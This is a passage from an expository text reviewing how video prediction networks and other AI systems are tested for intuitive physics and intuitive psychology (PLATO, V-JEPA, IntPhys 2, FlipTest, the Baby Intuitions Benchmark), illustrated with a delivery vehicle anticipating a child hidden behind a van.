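PLATO learned its physics from the training videos. Before the prediction network was trained, PLATO's surprise scores were no higher for impossible events than for possible ones, even with the masks. After that network had trained on 50,000 short videos, which the researchers count as 28 hours of experience, PLATO averaged 75 per cent across the five expectations. It also scored 97 per cent on one of ADEPT's drawbridge scenarios, with unfamiliar objects and no further training. Susan Hespos, a psychologist who wrote an editorial accompanying the paper, told Scientific American that learning from experience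 can achieve a lot but has limits.

The models in the table differ in more than architecture, however, because the masks also gave PLATO information. The masks' labels identify the ball coming out from behind a screen as the one that went in, and a model with a single code for the whole scene has no obvious way to use this. A vehicle on a street would need its own detector and tracker to produce such labels, and that might be much of the difficulty. Piloto and colleagues acknowledge that PLATO had this extra information, but reply that masks alone do not explain the result, because an earlier system that had masks but did not model how objects interact failed similar tests.

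They also noticed in early trials that PLATO's advantage was much smaller when the training videos resembled the test videos, but did not study this systematically. If the pattern holds in general, object structure helps most with events that differ from the training data, such as a child stepping out from behind a van.

### V-JEPA: prediction without built-in objects

V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, has no object masks, no separate memories for objects and no physics engine. It follows LeCun's proposal that systems should learn by predicting video, but it does not predict pixels. During training it processes clips of 16 frames, covering about three seconds, in these steps:

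1. The training program hides large blocks of the picture, in the same places for the whole clip.
2. A network called the encoder turns what is still visible into a representation, which is a long list of numbers for each small patch of video.
3. Another network, the predictor, uses this to predict the representation of the hidden parts.
4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and provides the target for the prediction.
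5. The program adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference between the prediction and the target.

A network trained to predict pixels has to predict every visible detail, down to each leaf on a hedge. V-JEPA's encoder can leave out details that can't be predicted from the rest of the clip and keep those that matter for what happens next. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every video the same representation. Using a slowly updated copy of the encoder to produce the targets helps to prevent this.

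Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested whether a network trained this way had learned any physics. They gave V-JEPA a few frames, had it predict the representations of the frames that followed, and measured

S_t = ‖ predicted representation − actual representation ‖₁

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The score for each video in a pair is the average of S_t over that video. The network was not trained on the test videos or on spotting impossible events.

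V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, a set of simulated videos about object permanence, continuity and constant shape. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, which is also simulated but covers ten properties, and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, which fills in missing pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two large language models that accept video. Garrido and colleagues asked these two models which video in each pair was impossible.

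V-JEPA's 98 per cent score rested on a small difference in surprise. In the object-permanence pairs, its average surprise was about 0.57, and only 0.008 higher for the impossible video than for its partner. The difference was too consistent across the 60 pairs to be due to chance. But average surprise varied by more than 0.008 among the possible videos, so a fixed threshold would misclassify many videos judged on their own. Using each video's highest surprise instead of its average widened the difference to about 0.03. With this measure, V-JEPA matched or beat people recruited online at judging single videos from IntPhys. Judging single videos is closer to a vehicle's situation, since a vehicle has no matching video in which the child did something else.

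Garrido and colleagues also compared a smaller V-JEPA with untrained networks on each property.

| Test set | Significant gain over untrained networks | No significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence (85.7% against 51.4%), continuity, constant shape | None |
| GRASP | Object permanence (70.7% against 54.1%), continuity, support, gravity, inertia | Constant colour, solidity, collision |
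| InfLevel-lab | Object permanence (72.1% against 52.5%) | Gravity, solidity |

V-JEPA's failures on InfLevel-lab are weak evidence about its expectations, because those tests require a system to remember a separate clip that introduces the objects, and V-JEPA's memory is too short for that. Its failures on GRASP are stronger evidence. They suggest that a vehicle using this network might expect a hidden child to still exist but not expect the van to block her path. Garrido and colleagues offer several possible reasons for these failures, including that objects interact less often in the training videos and that the network processes too few frames per second.

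When Garrido and colleagues trained the network on only 128 hours of online tutorials, it still got more than 70 per cent of the pairs right for each IntPhys property. But the training program ran through the videos about 2,000 times, to keep the total at the equivalent of 30 years. The type of footage also mattered, and a version trained only on short clips of actions, such as throwing something, scored close to chance. Changing which parts of the picture the program hid had less effect. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the score by only about five percentage points.

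The researchers conclude that understanding intuitive physics does not require hard-wired core knowledge. Their results support this for object permanence and continuity in short, simple videos. V-JEPA passes some of these tests without built-in objects, which ADEPT and PLATO had shown can be useful. But its designers chose its encoder and masking and had it predict representations, so it still has built-in machinery of the kind Marcus has in mind. The results are also evidence about what machines can do, and infants may do it differently.

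The scores also somewhat overstate V-JEPA's accuracy, which depends on how many frames it is given before it predicts. Garrido and colleagues generally chose the number that gave the best result for each property. They say they wanted to show the best performance each system could achieve. When they used one setting throughout, V-JEPA's scores fell but stayed above chance. On IntPhys they avoided having to choose a number, so the 98 per cent score is more reliable than the other two.

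### IntPhys 2: longer waits and moving cameras

Several of the same researchers then made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,416 realistic videos of about ten seconds each, made with a video-game engine. All the scenes involve hidden objects, which stay out of sight for longer than in earlier tests, sometimes because the camera turns away and back. The videos come in groups of four. In one group, a ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick in it. A video in which the ball carries straight on is possible only if the path has no brick.

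| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30% | 53.75% | 54.65% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22% | 57.51% | 56.40% |
| Cosmos | 85.42% | 49.41% | 48.84% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.40% | 53.75% | 53.49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.39% | 55.63% | 56.10% |
| People | not reported | 96.44% | 92.44% |

These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Even so, the fall from 98.30 to 53.75 per cent shows how narrow the earlier success was. Garrido and colleagues had identified prediction in an abstract representation space as the key to learning intuitive physics. But Cosmos, a video-generation model that Bordes and colleagues class as a pixel predictor, got 85 per cent of the original IntPhys pairs right, which weakens that part of their explanation.

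Some of the scores above 50 per cent on the main set may be luck. The researchers ran most systems about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. If 12 people tossed coins to judge the 506 pairs in the main set, the best score would be about 53.6 per cent on average, which is almost exactly V-JEPA's score. The comparison is rough because different settings of one network are less independent than 12 people. V-JEPA 2's 57.51 per cent is harder to explain this way. On the held-out set, which the researchers ran only once, it got 97 of 172 pairs right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 18.

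The language models, including Gemini, judged single videos, and their accuracy changed with the wording of the question. Most also did worse with more frames. In a check with three nearly identical recordings of each scene, slight differences in compression or cloud movement could change a model's answer. People also judged single videos, but the researchers combined three people's ratings by majority vote, which probably raised the human score a little.

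Bordes and colleagues suggest that memory is an important factor in V-JEPA's fall in score. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds at a time, so by the time a hidden object should reappear, the frames that showed it may no longer be part of the input. The network would then have no basis for predicting the object's return, even if it had learned that hidden objects persist. Realistic scenery does not seem to explain the fall, because V-JEPA scored only 52 per cent on the simplest scenes. Moving cameras don't explain it either, since V-JEPA did no better when the camera stayed still.

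If memory is the main problem, a designer could lengthen the network's memory without building in any knowledge of objects. LeCun could accept that kind of built-in machinery. The designer could instead add a separate memory for each object, as in ADEPT and PLATO. Bordes and colleagues did not test such a system, so their scores do not show that building in objects would help. ADEPT represents objects as egg-shaped lumps, so it would probably do badly on photorealistic scenes.

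### Training on what children see

Infants see the same few rooms every day, and their view lurches about as they move. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether V-JEPA would learn more from this kind of experience than from online tutorials. They trained it on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children between the ages of six and 32 months, and compared the resulting network with three others on IntPhys 2.

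| Network | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.7 million hours, mostly from other sources | 52% |
| VideoMAE | The same children's head-camera video | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |

V-JEPA 2 did no better than the networks that learned from the children's cameras, although it had trained on more than 3,600 times as much video. The network trained on 128 hours of tutorials came from Garrido and colleagues' experiments. Its training was enough to score over 70 per cent on IntPhys, but it was not enough here.

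Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and that networks may also need data about a child's own movements. They may be right, but every network scored close to chance on the test, so it cannot show which training data are best. Su and colleagues used only IntPhys 2, and the network might have learned something from the children's video that an easier test would detect. The result also fits Bordes and colleagues' suggestion that networks forget hidden objects too soon. If so, data about movement would not help unless the networks also had a longer memory. Su and colleagues acknowledge that SAYCam, for which each child wore a camera about two hours a week, contains far less than a child sees.

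They also plotted surprise frame by frame for two of the video pairs. The curves for the possible and impossible videos were almost the same, even in the pair that all the V-JEPA networks had judged correctly. A correct answer based on the average may therefore be due more to noise than to the violation. To address this, *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes marking where and when the violation is visible in the video, and counting prediction error only there. In the van example, this would be the patch of road where the child should be standing.

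### The Zero-shot World Model

Another group had more success with children's video by changing what the network had to predict. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of recordings from cameras worn by 34 children, which they equate to about three months of waking life. The network learns from pairs of frames less than half a second apart. It receives all of the earlier frame but only a random tenth of the later one (about 100 of 1,024 small patches), and has to predict the rest.

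The network has to take the appearance of a child's coat from the earlier frame, because a few patches are not enough to show it. The patches show where parts of the coat have moved, which lets the network work out how the rest moved. Training therefore pushes the network to separate how things look from how they move, even though the program chooses the patches at random and has no information about objects.

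Aw and colleagues then extract information from the trained network by changing its input slightly. To find the outline of the child, they shift one patch of her coat and check what else moves in the predicted frame. If the network has learned that the parts of a person usually move together, the rest of her will move and the van will not. The method needs no labelled examples, and on a standard test of finding objects it did about as well as several networks trained on human-drawn outlines.

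To test knowledge of physics, the researchers filmed a hand acting on one or two objects. The videos test whether an object moves as a whole, what happens when someone moves the top or bottom object of a stack, and whether one object pushes another along or leaves it behind. The network scored close to 100 per cent in almost every category. V-JEPA 2 did too with its usual training, but not when it was trained on the same children's video. This fits Su and colleagues' poor result with V-JEPA on SAYCam, though the tests are very different.

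The standard for a correct answer was low. The network was given where the hand would end up, and a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real later frame than the earlier frame was, so it only had to improve on predicting that nothing would move. The test contained no impossible events or hidden objects. Aw and colleagues say it does not cover object permanence, which would require memory over many frames. The network works with two frames, so it cannot keep track of a child who has been behind a van for several seconds. It also makes only one prediction, which blurs when the future is uncertain. If the child might come out at either end of the van, the network would tend to predict a faint smudge at both.

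What the network did learn depended heavily on the masking. In one comparison, the researchers hid 45 per cent of each frame instead of showing all of one frame and a tenth of the other. The total visible area was the same, but the network did substantially worse. By contrast, training on only 132 hours of video from one child made little difference to most results.

The masking rule therefore counts as built-in machinery, although it contains no facts about objects or people. It is also close to teaching by design, because the designers chose it to make the network separate appearance from motion. V-JEPA's hidden blocks are also built-in machinery, even though Garrido and colleagues present their result as evidence against hard-wiring. Both groups reject the need for extensive innate content, but Aw and colleagues emphasize the remaining structure more. They call their position "architectural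 nativism" and argue that scale is enough when data are abundant, but that a learner with a child's limited experience needs built-in structure. They add that evolution or an automated search could find this structure, which would make it compatible with Sutton's argument.

The procedure for finding objects is a harder case. It shifts a patch and collects whatever moves with it, which defines an object as a set of parts that move together. This definition is close to the principle of cohesion in Spelke's account of core knowledge. The network has to learn which parts move together, but the researchers supplied the definition. Aw and colleagues reply that any method of reading an answer out of a network includes an instruction of this kind, and they suggest that evolution might have wired such procedures into the brain. A nativist could fairly describe a procedure wired in this way as a small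 amount of innate content.

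## Testing whether video models track hidden objects and physical causes

A network can pass most of a surprise test while wrongly predicting that a hidden object has gone. For the four videos of the child and the van, suppose the network's predictions fall on a line where 0 is its representation of an empty road and 1 is its representation of the child. Suppose also that just before the van drives off, its prediction for the road behind the van is 0.4 if the child has walked there and 0.1 if nobody has. The network's surprise is the distance between this prediction and what appears when the van leaves.

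| Before the van drives off | After the van drives off | Possible? | Prediction | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child walks behind the van | Child | Yes | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Child walks behind the van | Empty road | No | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nobody walks behind the van | Empty road | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nobody walks behind the van | Child | No | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Comparing each possible video with each impossible one gives four pairs. The impossible video produces more surprise in three of them, so the network scores 75 per cent. But it fails the pair that matters most for the delivery vehicle. After a child has walked behind the van, a video that shows her there produces more surprise than one that shows an empty road. Her walk changed the prediction slightly, which was enough for the network to get the other pairs right. A vehicle that acted on whichever outcome was closer to the prediction would still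 treat the road as clear.

Prediction error can also respond to things unrelated to hidden objects. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) first tested V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, on videos of magic tricks. Its prediction error followed the amount of movement in the picture and did not pick out the moments viewers had rated as surprising. Either the network had no expectation about a vanished coin, or prediction error was too crude to reveal one. To find out which, they designed a test that examines the network's prediction for the hidden region.

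### The belief probe

They call the test a belief probe, although "belief" here means only which of two outcomes a prediction resembles. It works like this:

1. A program draws a ball rolling at constant speed across a textured background, sometimes with other shapes moving above it.
2. From a chosen frame onwards, the program removes the strip that contains the ball's path from the network's input. The rest of the picture stays visible.
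3. V-JEPA 2's encoder processes what is left, and its predictor fills in a representation of the missing strip. Both are frozen, meaning that the researchers do not train them any further.
4. The encoder also processes two complete versions of the video, which differ only inside the strip. The ball carries on in one and vanishes in the other.
5. The researchers check which version the prediction is closer to at the place where the ball should be.

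They repeat this in 60 scenes and report the fraction in which the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. The table gives this fraction for ViT-H, the middle of three sizes of V-JEPA 2, at different times after the ball was last visible.

| Test | At once | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| No ball drawn, same strip hidden | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
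| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Stationary ball, using a copy of the last view as the prediction | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Moving ball, with 90% of the surroundings also hidden | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The network lost a moving ball within 0.27 seconds, or one prediction step. With a stationary ball, it eventually did worse than a program that repeats the last thing it recorded. In another version of the test, an opaque box closed over the ball, slid along and opened again. The prediction contained the ball in 5 per cent of scenes after half a second in the box, and in none after two seconds. The smallest and largest versions of V-JEPA 2 also lost the moving ball almost immediately, so making the network bigger did not help.

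This same ViT-H network scored 84.2 per cent on IntPhys under Xie and Alanwar's scoring rule. The van example suggests how both results can be true. To see how much of the ball survived, they also measured where the prediction lay between the two versions:

α = ⟨ẑ − z_absent, z_present − z_absent⟩ / ‖z_present − z_absent‖²

Here ẑ is the prediction, and the other two terms are the encoder's representations of the strip without and with the ball. α is 0 when the prediction matches the empty strip and 1 when it matches the strip with the ball. Half a second after the ball disappeared, α averaged 0.43, compared with 0.14 when the program had never drawn a ball. These values are close to the invented positions in the van example. At 0.27 seconds, when no scene counted as "present", α was still 0.48. The drop from 0.92 to 0.00 exaggerates how much information the network lost, because a small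 shift moved most scenes across the midpoint.

The bottom row of the table shows an important exception. In training, V-JEPA 2 predicts from about a tenth of the picture. When the researchers also hid 90 per cent of the surroundings, ViT-H kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though the other two sizes still lost it. One explanation is that when the surroundings are visible, the predictor fills the gap from neighbouring parts of the same frame and makes little use of earlier frames. In another test, which fits this explanation, the researchers let the ball reappear in the last four frames, so that both ends of its hidden path were visible. The prediction changed only in the final hidden step, where the fraction rose from 0.00 to 0.15.

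Xie and Alanwar treat this explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, it is a problem for the delivery vehicle, because its cameras record nearly everything on the street except what is behind the van.

### What the encoder contains and the predictor leaves out

The encoder does not have the same problem. A simple classifier trained on its output could detect whether a visible ball was present with an accuracy of 1.00, and whether a closed box contained the ball with an accuracy of at least 0.91 for 3.5 seconds after the box had closed. But the encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames from before the box closed, so the result does not show that its output would still contain information about the ball once those frames had dropped out of its input.

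The researchers then applied the encoder's classifier to the predictor's output. It detected the ball in 2 per cent of scenes half a second after the box had closed, and in none after that. Yet a new classifier, trained on the predictor's output, almost always identified correctly whether a ball had gone into the box. The output therefore contains this information, but not in a form that resembles a ball in that place. With real hands, the information is lost earlier, as a classifier trained on the encoder's output did only slightly better than chance once a hand closed over a coin.

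Two other kinds of network also had trouble with hidden objects. The larger version of VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels, reconstructed a large hidden ball for 0.3 seconds, and the smaller versions did not reconstruct it at all. Cosmos predicts the next piece of video from earlier pieces, so the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to a box opening to reveal a ball and to the box being empty. When the box had stayed still for about a second, Cosmos favoured the ball in 97 per cent of scenes, relative to a control in which the ball had rolled out of the picture as the box closed. When the box had moved, the figure was only 53 per cent.

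Without that control, Cosmos would have seemed to track the ball in the moving box too, when compared with scenes in which no ball had ever appeared. It had learned to expect a ball somewhere in the scene, but not in the box that had carried it away. After a child climbs into a van, a driving system with the same fault might expect a child somewhere on the street, but not in the van.

All of the released models' curves come from videos made with one rendering program, with simple shapes and a single speed, and Xie and Alanwar have not repeated the two-version test on real footage of hidden objects. They tested Cosmos below the resolution it was trained on and left out V-JEPA 2-AC, the version trained to plan a robot's actions. Further training changed how long the predictor kept track of an object, so the failure is not inherent in predicting representations.

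### Looking for physics inside the network

The encoder's success with the closed box raises the question of how a network stores physical information when nobody has designed a place for it. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the output of each layer of the V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 encoders to tell possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy was close to 50 per cent in the early layers and rose sharply to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output.

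The researchers also made videos of a single ball with known speed and direction. Classifiers could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about the layer where they could first tell possible videos from impossible ones. The two abilities might therefore seem to use the same information, as they would in a physics engine, which stores an object's direction once and uses it for every calculation.

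Joseph and colleagues found little sign of this. They repeatedly removed whatever component a classifier was using to read direction, then trained a new classifier on the rest. Direction became unreadable only after they had removed about 40 to 50 components, which overlapped very little with the components that separated possible videos from impossible ones. The network seems to spread physical information over many components and to use different ones for different tasks.

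Both abilities did depend on some of the same processing. These networks use attention to combine information from different places and times in a video. When the researchers suppressed attention between nearby moments in the layers where the abilities first appeared, accuracy at telling possible videos from impossible ones fell from 78.3 to 51.9 per cent, while accuracy at classifying still photographs fell only from 33.7 to 30.3 per cent.

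The study is evidence that a network can learn usable physical information from video without a built-in, separate memory for each object. But the researchers trained their classifiers on labelled examples of impossible events, which V-JEPA 2 never received. A classifier can find information that the network's own predictor ignores, as in the closed-box case. The study also examined only encoders.

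Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, tried to show that a network uses this information by changing it and measuring the effect. Alam trained a classifier on a middle layer of VideoMAE. The classifier gives a representation f an "impossible" score of w·f + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Alam then added α times w/‖w‖ to the representation, which changed the classification. But this addition raises the score by α‖w‖ whatever the network has learned, because the same weights define both the change and the test. The result is therefore weak evidence that VideoMAE uses the information to predict anything.

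Comparing a generator's internal layers with its output also requires care. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) argues that video diffusion models, which turn random noise into video step by step, contain physical information that their videos do not show. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) looked for such hidden information in models that generate human movement. At first, the internal layers seemed to predict balance and flight better than the model's own estimate of the finished movement. After Ghorbani tuned the methods for reading both in the same way, adding information from a layer to the estimate improved the result by at most 0.01. One model's layers did contain extra information early in the process, but this advantage faded as the movement took shape.

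### Unfamiliar motion in generated video

Researchers can also compare a generator's videos with what would really have happened. It is hard to know whether a commercial model's training data contained similar scenes. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by making all the training videos themselves, using a two-dimensional simulator in which simple shapes moved and collided according to classical mechanics. They trained diffusion models to continue a video from its first frames, then measured how far the shapes strayed from their correct paths.

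The models were almost perfect on new videos with speeds and sizes within the training range. On new combinations of familiar elements, they improved as the team scaled up training. They failed when speeds or sizes lay outside the training range, and scaling up did not solve this. They seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule. Colour counted most towards similarity, followed by size, speed and shape.

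If a driving model generalised in this way, it might predict that a child on a fast scooter will move at the speed of a child on foot, because the two look alike. Aaronson and colleagues' theory gives no guarantee in such a case. But Kang and colleagues' models were small and trained on toy scenes. For a model trained on a large share of the world's video, fewer speeds and sizes will fall outside the range seen in training, though Kang and colleagues' results suggest that it could still fail on those that do.

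*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models from the Cosmos family on more realistic scenes, including five scenarios with hidden objects. Each model continued a short clip, and the researchers compared each object's position with the correct one in every frame. The score is the area where the object's predicted and correct outlines overlap, divided by the total area they cover. It is strict, since a square drawn half its width to one side of the right place scores only one third.

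A version of Cosmos-1 had the best average score, 0.45, over the first 33 frames. Over 121 frames, it averaged 0.26. In the shorter test, it averaged 0.46 on the hidden-object scenarios and 0.32 on three scenarios about falling and bouncing, so the low scores do not suggest a particular weakness with hidden objects. They may come mostly from small errors in motion that grow over time. Upadhyay and colleagues did not control what the models had trained on, so their results do not distinguish unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones.

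Measuring objects' positions can catch errors that we might miss by asking whether a video looks right, such as a child coming out from behind a van at the wrong end. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) introduces a test of whether video generators continue a process while it is out of view. *World Observer* (2026) objects that this and similar tests rely on a vision-language model, which takes images and answers in text, to decide whether an object's return looks natural.

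### FlipTest

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether video models respond to small physical differences that change what happens next. In one pair of images, a box sits near the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in the first image, so the box stays put, and 2.9 centimetres past the edge in the second, so it falls.

The researchers gave 11 video models a single starting image and a prompt that named both outcomes without explaining what decides between them. Each model generated one video, and two vision-language models judged which outcome it depicted. The test, called FlipTest, has three levels:

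- The first level uses 300 pairs of nearly identical images with opposite outcomes. A model solves a pair only if it gets both images right.
- The second uses four equally spaced positions, with the tipping point between the middle two. Subtracting how often a prediction changes at the outer steps from how often it changes at the middle step gives a score for selectivity. A model that changes its prediction at random scores about zero.
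- The third uses 30 positions in each scene, to find out where the prediction changes and how sharply.

The researchers also gave Gemini vision-language models the same starting images and asked them to predict the outcome in words.

| Level | Video models | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Best model: 31.3% of real pairs, 5.3% of simulated pairs | 87.3% of real pairs |
| Selectivity | Between −0.07 and +0.07 | +0.46 |
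| Rise in predicted events across the tipping point | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0.58 to 0.62 |

The best video model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3 per cent over real and simulated pairs. Random guessing would get 25 per cent, because each image has two possible outcomes and a model has to get both images right. The usual failure was giving the same answer for both images, which never solves a pair, so a model can score below chance without consistently predicting the wrong outcome. Among pairs with clear verdicts, the video models did this in 72 per cent of real pairs and 89 per cent of simulated ones.

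The scoring rule also lowers the results, because it counts a video as wrong if the judges disagreed about it or found it unclear. Someone guessing between two outcomes would never lose marks this way. If pairs containing such videos are excluded, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 solves 47 of 137 real pairs, or 34 per cent, which is better than guessing, but still only 8 of 112 simulated pairs. Luo and colleagues suggest that real photographs offer familiar visual clues to the outcome, while the simulated pairs differ only in the quantity that decides it. However, only 59 of the 300 "real" images come from footage that the researchers filmed. The rest are edited photographs or synthetic stills.

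Video models have to draw the outcome as well as predict it. To separate these tasks, the researchers put the correct outcome in the prompt. The best model's score rose from 18.3 to 73.7 per cent, so it could often draw an outcome that it had failed to predict. It still failed on more than a quarter of pairs, so drawing is part of the problem too. The researchers used one judge for this test instead of two. This is slightly more lenient, and would have raised the model's original score on real pairs from 31.3 to 34.7 per cent.

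### Measuring the scene

The vision-language models were least reliable close to the tipping point. When Gemini 4 Argon answered directly from the image, it was right on 74.2 per cent of images at the third level but only 38 per cent of those nearest the tipping point. The researchers then ran the same model as a coding agent that wrote programs to measure the image before answering. It made three mistakes on 480 images and solved 93.3 per cent of the real pairs. It did worst where the quantity that decided the outcome was hard to measure from a single viewpoint, as with a stack of books leaning on a prop.

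This is good evidence for explicit state, meaning a record of quantities such as the position of a box's edge, kept separate from the picture. It is much weaker evidence for hand-written physics. In another version, the agent also rebuilt the scene in a physics engine and ran it forward, but this changed its answer in only 4 of 761 cases. The agent could already predict the outcome from its measurements, and since nobody had written it a rule about falling boxes, it had presumably learned the relevant physics in training. ADEPT instead used learned detectors and a hand-written engine. Most of FlipTest's scenes depend on a single quantity, so an engine may still help when many objects interact over a longer time.

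The results also give some support to learning from other kinds of data. The vision-language models detected a difference that the video models missed, although both had the same image. Text that explains why things fall may have helped them. But they also differ from the video models in their design and other training data, and they only had to name the outcome, so FlipTest cannot show which of these factors mattered. More training on video of the same kind may not be enough, since the larger and newer video models in the test did little better than the others.

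Neither approach is ready for the delivery vehicle. The coding agent typically took about ten minutes per image, even with all the information it needed. The vehicle can't locate a child by measuring an image she isn't in, so it needs a record from before she disappeared, such as a stored track. V-JEPA 2's encoder can supply information about an object while the object is visible, but Xie and Alanwar did not test whether adding a memory to such a network would preserve that information. They say they would first add a model with built-in memory to their experiments.

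## Testing what machines expect of other agents

The delivery vehicle's stored track records where the child was and how fast she was walking when the van hid her. But what she does next depends on where she wants to go, what is in her way and whether she knows the vehicle is coming. Psychologists call reasoning about such things intuitive psychology, or theory of mind when it includes what other people perceive and believe. Researchers have tested machines for this kind of reasoning with animations in which simple shapes behave like agents, and with written stories about people.

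### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned several infant experiments into a test for machines. The videos show a grid from above, where coloured shapes with no eyes or limbs play the parts of agents and objects. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials, in which an agent behaves consistently, and then a test trial. A system judges a pair of test trials correctly if its largest prediction error is higher for the unexpected one. There are five kinds of task:

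- In the preference task, an agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times. The objects then swap places, and the agent should follow its object to the new place.
- In the multiple-agent task, a different agent appears at the end. The first agent's preference says little about which object this one will choose.
- In the inaccessible-goal task, barriers surround the preferred object. The agent's choice of the other object should now be less surprising than when it could reach both.
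- In the efficiency task, an agent goes round a barrier, which then moves or disappears. The agent should take the new shortest route. Some episodes use an agent that made detours around nothing, and a system should not expect efficiency from that one.
- In the instrumental task, an agent fetches a key to remove a green barrier around its object. It should fetch the key only when the barrier is in the way.

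Systems can train on 28,000 background episodes, all of which end as expected. These episodes contain the parts of the test tasks but don't combine them as the tests do. For example, in some episodes an agent chooses between two objects right beside it, and in others an agent crosses the grid to a single object, but no agent crosses the grid to reach the object it prefers.

Gandhi and colleagues trained three neural networks on these episodes. Two predict the agent's next move, and the third predicts the next video frame. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly, where guessing would score 50. The last column is for a later model with hand-written assumptions about agents.

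| Task | Move predictor, simple | Move predictor, recurrent | Frame predictor | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| Multiple agents | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency: old path, barrier changed | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 94.9 |
| Efficiency: efficient or inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 96.6 |
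| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Instrumental: barrier sometimes blocks the object | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 99.7 |

The networks scored high mostly because they had learned to predict short routes, which is enough when a task tests only whether an agent will take one. The two recurrent networks usually predicted that an agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. The simple move predictor scored well below chance on the preference task because it had learned to expect the agent at the old place. On the instrumental task, the networks expected agents to go straight to the object, so they did well without a barrier and poorly when one blocked the way.

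Later networks corrected some of these faults but not others. The video transformer in Hein and Diepold's *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* scored 80.8 per cent on preference but only 49.2 per cent with multiple agents. It had learned that an agent has a favourite object, but not that this preference is specific to that agent. IRENE, the network in Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling's *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (2023), receives a list of the shapes and their spatial relations instead of pixels. It scored 74.9 per cent with multiple agents and 83.5 per cent on blocking barriers, but only 48.5 per cent on preference.

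IRENE also shows that a model can score higher after learning less. It scored 52.4 per cent when a green barrier was present but not in the way. When Bortoletto and colleagues left the key-and-barrier episodes out of its training, that score rose to 92.7 per cent. They suggest that a network that has learned nothing about these barriers ignores them, which gives the right answer whenever the barrier is irrelevant. Similarly, a vehicle that ignored temporary fences when predicting pedestrians' paths would do well on most streets, because fences are rarely in the way.

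### Infants and the same videos

The benchmark's name implies that babies can do these tasks. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) checked this by showing BIB videos over Zoom to 58 infants aged about 11 months. They counted the inefficient agent as a separate task, for a total of six, and 47 to 49 infants completed each task.

The infants looked reliably longer at the unexpected ending when an agent abandoned its usual object (p = 0.049) and when an efficient agent took a needless detour (p = 0.008). A smaller first experiment had found the same two effects. In the other four tasks, the differences could easily have been due to chance. With multiple agents, the infants if anything looked longer at the ending that should have surprised them less. Stojnić and colleagues suggest explanations for each case. For example, the new agent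 may have attracted attention because it was new, and the infants had never used a key like the one in the instrumental task.

In an earlier version of the paper, Stojnić and colleagues compared the infants directly with three networks similar to the original ones. The networks' surprise scores were higher when an efficient agent took a detour, which matched the infants' responses. But the scores were also higher when an agent followed its preferred object to a new place, which the infants had expected it to do.

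This comparison supports the claim that these networks lacked infants' expectation that agents pursue objects rather than places. It gives much less support to the claim that BIB measures infant-like knowledge in general. A system that scores 99 per cent with multiple agents does something that 11-month-olds did not do with these videos. Its score measures agreement with the designers' account of how agents behave, which is useful for engineering but provides little evidence about what is innate.

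### A model that assumes agents plan

The Bayesian model in the table comes from Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. They wrote down how an agent gets from a preference to a movement:
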